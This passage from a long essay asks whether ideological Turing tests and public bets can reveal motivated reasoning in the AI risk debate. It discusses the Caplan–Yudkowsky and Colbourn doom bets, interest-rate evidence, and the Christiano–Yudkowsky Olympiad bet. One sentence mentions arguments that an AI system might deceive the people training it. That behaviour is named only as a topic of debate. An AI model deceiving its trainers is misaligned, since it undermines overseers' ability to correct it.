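Short statements may make the test too easy. One reader objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't very different. Caplan's judges could have asked follow-up questions for an hour. The researchers collected their statements in 2019, before ChatGPT. A writer today could have a chatbot produce a convincing paragraph in seconds, so a serious test on AI risk would probably have to be live, or at least supervised.

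Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured how much people agreed with reasons given for a position, instead of asking them to guess which were fake. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of the disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with these reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. A reason passed if the people it was meant to represent agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with reasons written by their own side.

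| People imitating their opponents | Opponents agreed or strongly agreed | Opponents agreed at least as much as with their own side's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Voted to leave the EU | 46% | 64% |
| Voted to remain in the EU | 44% | 66% |

Vegans and non-vegans did equally well once Brand and colleagues allowed for non-vegans' lukewarm ratings of reasons written by other non-vegans, which averaged only 4.49 out of 7. The middle column alone makes vegans look much worse at understanding the other side. Ratings from AI skeptics could easily mislead in the same way. Some skeptics think AI will stay weak for a long time, others think it will be powerful but easy to control, and each group may reject the other's reasons. A concerned writer who stated one of these positions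 perfectly might still get low ratings from a mixed panel of skeptics.

Before the rating, the researchers rewrote all the reasons in the first person and removed sarcasm and insults. One participant had described vaccine opponents as idiots who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The editing kept the ratings focused on substance, which Bensinger would approve of, but it also removed the kind of slip that might have exposed an impostor in Caplan's chat room.

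People can't always imitate the other side well. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people did a poor job of pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. The high pass rates from familiar disputes may not carry over to AI risk, because most adults have heard both sides of Brexit many times, but far fewer have heard a detailed argument about why an AI system might deceive the people training it, or why one economist thinks such systems are a century away.

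### Liron Shapira as Robin Hanson

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity. He puts his "P(doom)", the probability he assigns to such a catastrophe, at around 50 percent. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira says that the economist Robin Hanson put his below 1 percent. To prepare for their debate, Shapira played Hanson and argued against doom, while David Xu argued for it.

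He had read nearly everything Hanson had written on the subject and listened to his interviews, but he admits in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that the exercise "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". He explains that most of his guests have only a few connected beliefs about AI, so he can soon give their answers himself. Hanson's beliefs support one another in many places, and when asked about any of them, Hanson would bring up another study.

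Hanson's position is easy to get wrong. He thinks AI that matches human abilities could be a century away, because he extrapolates from how quickly machines have been taking over human jobs. By Shapira's account, he also expects something to cut the world economy's doubling time from 15 years to two months. An impostor who knew only the first belief might conclude that Hanson expects a quiet future. A good set of questions would have tested whether the man playing Hanson knew that Hanson holds both beliefs.

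The role-play lacked most of what makes Caplan's proposal a test. Listeners knew they were hearing Shapira, no real skeptics answered the same questions alongside him, nobody voted, and there was no score. Shapira judged his own performance, and writers in the American experiment were very bad at judging theirs. His verdict is a little more believable than theirs because it was unfavorable to him and because he had heard Hanson's actual answers by then.

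Those answers would have made a proper test easy to run. Shapira could have written the answers he expected Hanson to give to twenty questions and asked Hanson the same questions. People who know Hanson's work could then have read both sets of answers without names and tried to pick out the real ones. Passing as Hanson would be harder than passing as a generic skeptic, since an impostor can pass as a generic skeptic by repeating what most skeptics say.

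A test would have been useful for Hanson too. One commenter on Shapira's analysis thought Hanson seemed not to have skimmed the best-known doom scenarios, and objected to his comparing superintelligent AI to corporations. Hanson may have known the scenarios and thought little of them. Asking him to spend an hour arguing as Shapira would have been a good way to find out.

Shapira has since used the format again in another episode of *Doom Debates*, about whether Yudkowsky's rhetoric encourages violence. The episode has a segment of about fifteen minutes titled "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test". His guest could object to anything that sounded wrong, which is a reasonable check on substance, but the guest knew who was speaking and so was not a blind judge.

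Nobody seems to have published a blind ideological Turing test on AI risk, though a small or private one could have gone unnoticed. The idea is familiar, though, on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. *Ideological Turing Tests*, a list of posts there, includes the results of a test on vegetarianism.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

If a skeptic repeatedly fails to pass as someone concerned about AI risk, and the judges are reacting to substance rather than slang, then the skeptic doesn't understand the concerned position well enough to have rejected it for good reasons. The same goes for a concerned person who can't pass as a skeptic. Their conclusion might still be correct, but they have been arguing against views the other side doesn't hold.

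Failing the test may hint at motivated reasoning, but it can also have another cause. A 2013 post on Econlib describes a 1972 study by Dawes and colleagues, who suggested that people exaggerate their opponents' views either because moderate positions are harder to take in or because exaggerated arguments are easier to dismiss. Only the second explanation is motivated reasoning, and a failed test looks the same either way. The post adds that the test counters the temptation to exaggerate, because people who describe an opponent's view accurately make their own rejection of it more credible.

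We learn much less when someone passes. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, posed as a white supremacist over the phone so convincingly that the local Ku Klux Klan wanted him to lead its chapter. He had learned how Klansmen think without giving their arguments any weight, and he was right not to. A good trial lawyer or novelist can also present a case without intending to weigh it. Brand and colleagues say that a test of mimicry reveals nothing about what the mimic believes.

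Failing the test is stronger evidence that someone is unfair than passing is that they are fair. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who argue about AI weigh the other side's arguments fairly, and that 90 percent of them would pass. The other half don't, but 70 percent of them would pass anyway because they know the arguments. A pass would then raise the chance that someone is fair from 50 percent to about 56 percent, while a failure would lower it to 25 percent.

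The test may be even less informative than that. The American researchers expected committed partisans to be worse at imitating their opponents, but strong Democrats and Republicans did it just as well as moderates. In Thaler's experiment, described earlier, strong partisans' trust in a message depended more than other people's on whether they liked it. The two studies gave different tests to different people, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, though, people with strong motives and people with weak ones pass at about the same rate, so passing is almost no evidence about motive.

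Brand and colleagues found that people who passed thought better of their opponents. In the Brexit group, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed. In the veganism group, under the fairer scoring rule, 58 percent of those who passed and 56 percent of those who failed denied that their opponents were immoral. The scoring rule that made vegans look so bad had widened that gap to 70 percent against 44. A difference of two or three points is weak evidence that the test measures open-mindedness.

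Caplan himself gave a reason to doubt that passing reflects objectivity. He expected libertarians to win because they learn mainstream economics as part of their degrees, while liberals learn libertarian arguments only if they choose to. If so, a pass might reflect only a person's education. An AI safety researcher who spent years in ordinary machine learning departments would have the same advantage over a colleague who had never met anyone worried about extinction. However, the experiments offer little support for the idea that exposure explains who passes. In the British study, people who said they often read about a dispute, or discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. In the American one, having friends in the other party made little difference.

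Caplan also argued that a position is more likely to be true if people who understand it almost always agree with it, and less likely if people who can explain it well still reject it. This doesn't help either side much in the AI dispute, because concerned and skeptical forecasters in one project could summarize each other's arguments and still disagreed.

### Whether arguing the other side changes minds

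A defender of the test could reply that its value lies in the preparation. Someone who spends a week learning to argue that AI is safe, or that it isn't, may find the arguments more persuasive than they expected. There is some evidence that arguing has this effect, since people Little and Nunnari assigned to argue for a proposition leaned toward it afterwards.

That result is awkward for the defender, because part of the shift was probably motivated reasoning. A concerned person who argues the skeptical side for a week may simply add a bias in the other direction. The new bias could still be useful if it happened to cancel an existing one, but nobody would know whether it had gone too far or not far enough. The experiment also didn't single out people who were arguing against a view they already held, or test whether the change lasted.

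Effects of this kind can fade quickly. *From Division to Dialogue* describes an exercise in which people on opposite sides of Brexit practiced listening to each other and looking for common ground. Afterwards, they felt warmer toward the other side than a control group did and were less likely to attribute its opinions to irrationality. A month later, most of the improvement had gone. Arguing the other side's case, which the exercise did not involve, might have a more lasting effect.

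Shapira's own estimate doesn't seem to have moved. He put it at about 50 percent when he debated Hanson, and he still gave that number in 2026, in *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*. In a comment under his analysis of the debate, apparently by him, he says he would worry less if he thought, as Hanson does, that human-level AI was fifty or more years away. He adds that the arguments he has heard that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is easier than he thinks seem "very weak and misguided". Someone could say that either after studying those arguments closely and finding them bad or after learning to recite them without ever taking them seriously.

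## The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet on the end of the world

Bryan Caplan, who proposed the ideological Turing test, is also known for his public bets, including one on whether AI will end the world. Unlike the test, a bet requires people to put money behind their own views.

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect afterward. When Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017, the optimist therefore paid first, so that the pessimist could spend the money while the world still existed. According to the announcement by Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

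Under the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote, the world has not ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would therefore lose the bet if AI killed most people or permanently took power from the survivors, although many definitions of existential catastrophe include such an outcome. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

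Yudkowsky explained in a comment under the announcement why he had wanted the bet. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, having bet that the Go program AlphaGo wouldn't beat the champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump wouldn't win the presidency. Caplan had won every bet he made. Yudkowsky proposed to exploit this winning streak by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He added that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck. That hints at pessimism, but comparing the odds with his credence wasn't his reason for accepting the bet.

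### What the odds imply

Suppose both men had cared only about the money. If r is the yearly real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, $100 invested for 13 years grows to 100(1 + r)¹³. If p is the probability that AI ends the world before 2030, the expected repayment is 200(1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

With no interest, the break-even credence is 50 percent. At a real rate of 3 percent, $100 grows to about $147, and the break-even falls to 27 percent. At about 5.5 percent, the money doubles in 13 years and the break-even is zero. Caplan called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

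Someone should prefer Yudkowsky's side of the bet if their credence in doom by 2030 is above the break-even, and Caplan's if it is below. At 3 percent interest the break-even is 27 percent, so Caplan's willingness to bet shows only that he put the chance of doom by 2030 below that. Joe Carlsmith could have bet on the same side, even though his 10 percent estimate was high enough for him to take the danger seriously. Refusing Yudkowsky's side also shows little, because someone could expect AI to kill everyone by 2060 and still give it only a 10 percent chance of happening before 2030.

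Yudkowsky's side is harder to interpret because he might have been able to borrow elsewhere. If he could get an ordinary loan at a real rate below 5.5 percent, the loan would be better than the bet whatever he believed about AI. He would owe less if the world survived, and nobody would collect either debt if it didn't. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point in the comments, asking whether he would still have to pay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought the bet was just a loan unless its purpose was to put two prominent people on record.

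Caplan also had to consider whether Yudkowsky would pay. A 10 percent chance that he wouldn't, even if the world survived, lowers Caplan's break-even at 3 percent interest from 27 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance lowers it to 8 percent. One reader thought the chance that both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it mattered more than anything about AI.

The stakes were also tiny for two well-known writers over 13 years, so either could have accepted the bet for fun. Another commenter described a bet with longer odds, in which he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky can expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1 percent. The bet has no deadline, so it concerns how dangerous such an AI would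 be, not how soon it will arrive.

### Colbourn's bets

In 2024 Vasco Grilo made a similar but much larger bet with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn expected human-level AI within five years and gave it about a 90 percent chance of causing doom. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year over the next decade. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses.

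*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced that Caplan had paid Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" in the post) $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on 1 January 2030. Colbourn was the first person to take up his offer since Yudkowsky. Caplan preferred these terms because he would double his money in under four years instead of thirteen. He said that people worried about AI should think he was more likely to lose than in 2017, given how fast AI had advanced.

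| Bet | Paid first | Repaid if humans survive | Length | Break-even credence at 3% real interest | Real rate at which it is an ordinary loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 27% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 44% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | just under 4 years | about 44% | at least 19% |

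Colbourn's side of these bets is harder to explain as cheap borrowing, since few people with good credit pay 20 percent a year above inflation. He said his main aims were to show that he was serious and to get money to PauseAI while it could still help. He also considered the odds. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that doom would cancel his debt to Grilo, and he expected his investments to more than double by the time it was due.

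Critics told Colbourn that he could serve those aims more cheaply by borrowing €10,000 and donating it. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10 percent a year, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15. Even at 15 percent, he would owe about €16,700 after 3.7 years, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. The loan would have put his collateral at risk, and he couldn't have used it to make the same public statement. The publicity may have been worth the difference to him, but the more he valued it, the less we can infer about his credence from his acceptance of the bet.

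Grilo also wanted to raise money for animal welfare. Most of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. He expected stocks to return 5 percent a year after inflation, so he calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he would receive at least 60 percent of the repayment on average. Someone who put the combined chance of extinction and default at 35 percent could have made the same bet, so it was hardly a test of his one-in-ten-million estimate.

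### Why these bets are hard to arrange

The pessimist must be able to repay a debt they expect never to come due. If Colbourn kept €20,000 in reserve for Grilo, he would have less money to use before 2028 than if he had never bet. He benefits only if he can use the money now and replace it later, or if PauseAI can do much more with €10,000 today than he could with €20,000 in 2028.

A sincere pessimist may also be a bad credit risk. Someone who is nearly certain that everyone will die, and who thinks more money could help prevent it, has a strong reason to spend the money they would need to repay the bet. Grilo considered this, but he expected the world to look much the same in 2027, and so expected Colbourn to be no more desperate than before. A skeptic must therefore rely on the pessimist's reputation, or on the pessimist becoming less pessimistic before the money is due.

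Collateral would help, but Colbourn had heard secondhand from a lawyer that a contract securing such a bet against his house would be unenforceable. An automated contract would have to hold cryptocurrency worth far more than the debt, in case prices fell.

Some people have suggested betting on a policy instead, such as whether the United States will pass a moratorium on new data centers before 2030. Someone worried about AI risk who thinks a moratorium would improve humanity's chances could bet that it will pass. If they won, they would expect to live long enough to use the money. But they might accept poor odds for that reason, which would make it harder to infer how likely they think a moratorium is.

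### Interest rates as a market-wide bet

If the trouble with private bets is that they are small and awkward, financial markets might offer something better. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates already show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be far richer soon. If enough investors believed either, they would save less and borrow more, and rates would rise. In its simplest form, the relationship is

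r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance that they will be dead), g is expected economic growth, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time.

In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of going extinct within a year. If this person borrows $10 at zero interest, they expect to repay $5 on average. They should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100 percent, at which point they would have to repay double what they borrowed, as in Caplan's bets.

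The post also models the 30-year real interest rate, using published forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive. The model assumes a 15 percent chance that the AI wipes out humanity and an 85 percent chance that it raises growth to 30 percent a year. The resulting rate is 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI never comes. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues conclude that either such AI is probably further off than many forecasters think, or investors are making an enormous mistake. They estimate that anyone who could exploit that mistake would have at least $1 trillion at stake in US government bonds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds.

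Yudkowsky objects that traders move prices toward the truth because they expect to profit once everyone else sees it, which would never happen if extinction were sudden. A trader who knew that everyone would die in 2030 could profit only if other traders became convinced some time beforehand, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would. Low interest rates would then show that investors don't expect a general panic, which could be true even if everyone were going to die.

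Chow and colleagues accept that a sudden catastrophe could leave no time for prices to correct, but answer that a person can still gain by borrowing now, even if prices never do. That works only for people who can get large long-term loans without setting aside the money to repay them, a condition Colbourn had difficulty meeting. If AI instead brings several years of rapid growth or visible disasters first, Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker, because traders would have time to collect their profits.

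Economists also disagree about the direction of the effect. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could raise interest rates well before it arrived. In a later model by Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

The data are no clearer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes research by Andrews and Farboodi in which a set of AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 appeared to lower long-term US bond yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. But yields typically rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Including those releases makes the total effect hard to distinguish from zero.

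Even if the original theory is right, interest rates can't settle the dispute between people worried about AI risk and skeptics. In the model, the 30-year rate rises only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent when the chance that transformative AI destroys humanity goes from 0 to 100 percent. Low rates are therefore about as much evidence against paradise in ten years as against extinction.

### What a bet shows about bias

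Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he sees this as a sign that they don't take their own view seriously. People do respond to news about how long they will live. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and a study of Huntington's disease, in which people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A concerned person who saves for retirement exactly as they would if AI were harmless should at least ask why. But someone who gives humanity a 50 percent chance of survival still has a 50 percent chance of needing a pension, and may prefer to spend their remaining years trying to prevent the catastrophe rather than enjoying themselves.

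A bet can therefore give some evidence about whether a person acts on their stated credence, but it can't show how they arrived at it. Little shows that a motivated person and an unmotivated one with a different prior can hold the same credence, and so should accept the same bets. Money at stake doesn't remove the bias, since Thaler's participants favored messages they welcomed even when they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

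We would learn more from the smallest repayment a skeptic would accept than from the fact that they accepted double. At 3 percent real interest over four years, a skeptic with a 1 percent credence in doom should be willing to pay $100 now for about $114 later, while one with a 20 percent credence would want about $141. Someone who claims to be at 1 percent but refuses $120 may have found that they don't quite believe their own number. Or they may doubt that the other person will pay, since a 20 percent chance of default would by itself raise the repayment they need to about $142.

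Waiting for the result doesn't help much, because only the skeptic can collect on a bet like this. Caplan could make any number of these bets, however reckless, and keep his perfect record. If everyone is alive in January 2028, an observer who was evenly split between Colbourn's 50 percent and Grilo's near-zero estimate should favor Grilo's by about two to one, but will have learned nothing about either man's motives. Someone worried about AI risk can win and be paid only if the bet is about something people will survive, such as what AI will be able to do in a few years.

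## Bets on what AI will soon be able to do

The best-known bet on AI's near-term abilities is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worry about AI risk but disagree about how abruptly AI will advance. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, with AI visibly speeding up the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky doubts the world will get such a warning.

### The terms of the Olympiad bet

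In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a question on which their views implied different answers. Yudkowsky listed events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect a $10 trillion training run in time either. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

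They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where high school students try to solve six hard problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky doubled the 8 percent that forecasters on the website Metaculus then gave, and put the chance at more than 16 percent. Christiano invited him to go higher and, when he didn't, treated his estimate as exactly 16 percent.

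Both men therefore expected AI to fail, but Yudkowsky was less sure. The post mentions no money. The winner would get what Christiano called "epistemic credit", meaning people should trust his forecasts more. Yudkowsky would get no credit for a silver or bronze medal, because Christiano thought those much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20 percent.

Christiano separately gave a less than 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem. Problem 6 normally counted as the hardest, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this prediction.

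Before anyone knew the result, Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He might raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and that of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30 to 50 percent. He would also suspect that he had been overconfident about the future in general. But he didn't think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete, because few companies had invested in proving theorems.

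### How the 2025 results fit the terms

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and failed the sixth. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, as Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and the cutoff for gold was 35.

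Before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed criteria for conceding. They appeared on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold page where people could bet on the outcome. The table compares these criteria, and the clauses from 2021 and 2022, with what happened.

| Clause | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gold medal at one of the four Olympiads | Both systems reached the cutoff |
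| Enough problems fully correct, with no partial credit | Five complete solutions each |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Both companies say they kept to this |
| Built before the contest and not adjusted after it | Both companies announced within days of the closing ceremony, soon enough for Christiano to give them the benefit of the doubt |
| Released to the public beforehand (a rule of the original "IMO grand challenge") | Neither was, but Yudkowsky had set this rule aside in 2021 and Christiano's criteria omit it |
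| Hardest problem solved (Christiano's separate prediction) | Neither system solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem |

Google's score is better supported than OpenAI's. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's 35 points. OpenAI worked without the organizers and had three former medalists grade its proofs, according to the announcement copied in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a team's score can change greatly if the team gets extra time or help, or submits only its best attempts. He declined to comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its methods in advance.

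Christiano had thought about several of these problems. His criteria let a system produce many candidate proofs as long as the system itself chose which one to submit, but they didn't let a company make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He was prepared to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Google had given its model some general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems, which the criteria didn't rule out.

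The deadline was ambiguous, which could have caused an argument. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required a system built before the July contest. Christiano said he would have put the probability at about 10 percent instead of 8 if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. The difference didn't matter because both results came in July.

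Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought the outcome was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem, and it didn't. That seems too generous to Christiano. He made two predictions, and the one about gold went against him. It was also the only one for which Yudkowsky gave a rival number. According to a comment under Christiano's post, Christiano confirmed the result and the Manifold market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor. It is less clear whether Christiano then raised his other credences as much as he had said he would, or how Yudkowsky interpreted his win.

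### How much credit Yudkowsky earned

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so the result favors Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. An observer who had given each man a 50 percent chance of being the better forecaster should now give Yudkowsky 67 percent.

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, which would have moved the observer only from 50 to 52 percent. A loss would have counted little against Yudkowsky, but he also expected to lose. Over many such bets, one win for Yudkowsky would have canceled nearly eight losses.

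Christiano called the 2 to 1 ratio "1 bit" of credit, because a bit is one doubling of the odds. He first wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight after a win. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would move the observer only to 51 percent. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general instruction. Each man had spent at most a few hours on the question, and observers already knew a lot about both from other sources.

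How they chose the question also matters. Christiano later pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's that he disagreed with most. Someone who looks through a hundred of a rival's predictions will probably find one that is badly off, even if the rival is usually right. Christiano was also uneasy that his own forecast was the unusual one. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16 percent, and another gave 30 percent as their own forecast. The gold medal favors that forecast over Yudkowsky's by nearly 2 to 1, and someone who thinks AI is harmless could have made the same forecast.

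Christiano said he would have preferred a larger set of bets, and it would need to be much larger. Suppose Yudkowsky gave 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent on each of many unrelated questions, and Yudkowsky's numbers were right. Each question would provide an average of only 0.05 bits of evidence in his favor, because his occasional large gains would barely outweigh his frequent small losses. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right forecaster would take nearly 90 questions, or a little over 100 if Christiano's numbers were right. If they disagreed by 75 percent to 25, five or six questions would be enough. They had looked for a sharper disagreement than the Olympiad but hadn't found one that would be settled in time.

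### From a gold medal to catastrophe

The same 2 to 1 ratio doesn't apply to existential catastrophe. It would apply only if a gold medal were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, but a world in which AI becomes very capable and stays under control would produce gold medals too.

Christiano's own numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much someone's credence in catastrophe should change. Suppose someone follows him in moving from 30 to 50 percent on a hard takeoff and, for illustration, gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance after a hard takeoff and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Their credence in catastrophe rises from 13 percent (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10) to 15 percent (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10). Doubling the odds of catastrophe directly would have raised it to 23 percent.

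Even the move from 30 to 50 may be too large. Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that AI systems could already solve problems of roughly this difficulty. Google had announced in May that its model had solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad. Problem 6 was so difficult that failing it rules out only extremely rapid progress. Problem 3 was also easier than usual, with over 15 percent of the human contestants solving it, a higher share than in any of the previous ten years.

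On the other hand, Christiano had mostly pictured a specialized theorem-proving program getting lucky in a year with a low cutoff, but two language models reached a high one. OpenAI said its model wasn't built for the contest. If that is right, how AI won the medal should affect beliefs about its general progress more than the medal itself does, but the bet had no clause about method.

### What Christiano said about his own bias

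For anyone interested in motivated reasoning, the most useful thing from the bet is a short passage in Christiano's comments on Manifold. When the subject first came up, he thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach, but he revised that a great deal within a week, after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. Looking back, he thought he had overestimated how hard the tasks were because mathematics contests were his own field (he had competed in the 2008 Olympiad). He also thought this bias and "a desire for consistency" had lowered his final estimate.

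Wanting to stay consistent with what one has just said in public is a common motive. Christiano admitted to it before he lost the bet, though by then AI had already reached silver-medal standard and he could see that he might lose. He didn't think it explained most of his error. He said AI had progressed faster in mathematics than in about 90% of the futures he had imagined.

That may be true, but anyone who gives an event 8 percent and then sees it happen will find that things went faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures they had imagined. Someone whose 8 percent was wishful would say the same thing. His account of his own bias is therefore still introspection. The bet did help by keeping the original numbers public, so that he couldn't misremember them as higher.

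### Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan's bet on his own exams led to a clearer change of mind. In late 2022 ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) took this as a sign that AI was overrated. He estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies are greatly oversold, and said enthusiasm for AI looked "more like a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction".

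Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet $500, paid in advance, against Caplan's $500. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five of them, with one attempt at each. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an exam he considers flawed or unfairly graded.

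Three months later, a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan graded the answers at 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and would have placed fourth in the class. He first suspected that the exam was in the training data, but friends who knew the subject told him it wasn't. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

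Within three months, Caplan went from thinking he was very likely to win the bet to thinking he was very unlikely to. He had at first expected an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam had been an independent coin toss, the chance of at least five A's in six would have been 7 in 64, or 11 percent, giving him an 89 percent chance of winning. Exams taken by the same AI aren't independent, so his true chance would have been somewhat lower.

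Barnett (2023) was cautious in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, even though he was ahead. He had graded GPT-4 himself and also given it an A, but not by a huge margin, and he wasn't yet sure that the model could win him the bet. GPT-4 later scored 74 on a new midterm from the fall of 2023, where 50 was enough for an A, which removed most of the remaining doubt about training data. Caplan introduced this result in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* with the Bible's story of doubting Thomas. A Manifold listing has since put Caplan's chance of winning at 7 percent.

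### Whether losing changed the larger view

Caplan's view of AI as a technology has changed a good deal. He used to compare it to a mass hysteria, but in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* he compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He remains "skeptical that AI will do anything dramatic anytime soon". His view on extinction doesn't seem to have changed at all. When he announced his bet with Greg Colbourn in 2026, he wrote that he scoffs at the idea.

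An unfriendly reader could see motivated reasoning here, since Caplan counted a D against AI and an A should therefore count in its favor. But a machine that passes economics exams may still be slow to change the economy, and it may have no tendency to kill anyone. A commenter on the original bet had already objected that schoolwork has little overlap with the skills people use in jobs. Caplan's position is coherent, but he could also hold it because he wants to keep as much of his old view as possible.

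Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40. If he still gave 25 percent afterward, he would owe people an explanation. Nobody can demand the same of Caplan, because he never wrote down beforehand what losing would imply about anything except exams.

Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had bet that AI would reach certain milestones more slowly than some people expected. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them explains why they were likely to lose. His timelines "were simply too long", and he hadn't noticed that existing trends already meant they would lose unless progress slowed sharply. He treated the bet as evidence about his general view rather than blaming only the choice of milestones. The concession is a good sign, but someone who had come to prefer the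 new view for other reasons would concede just as readily.

### Bets on growth

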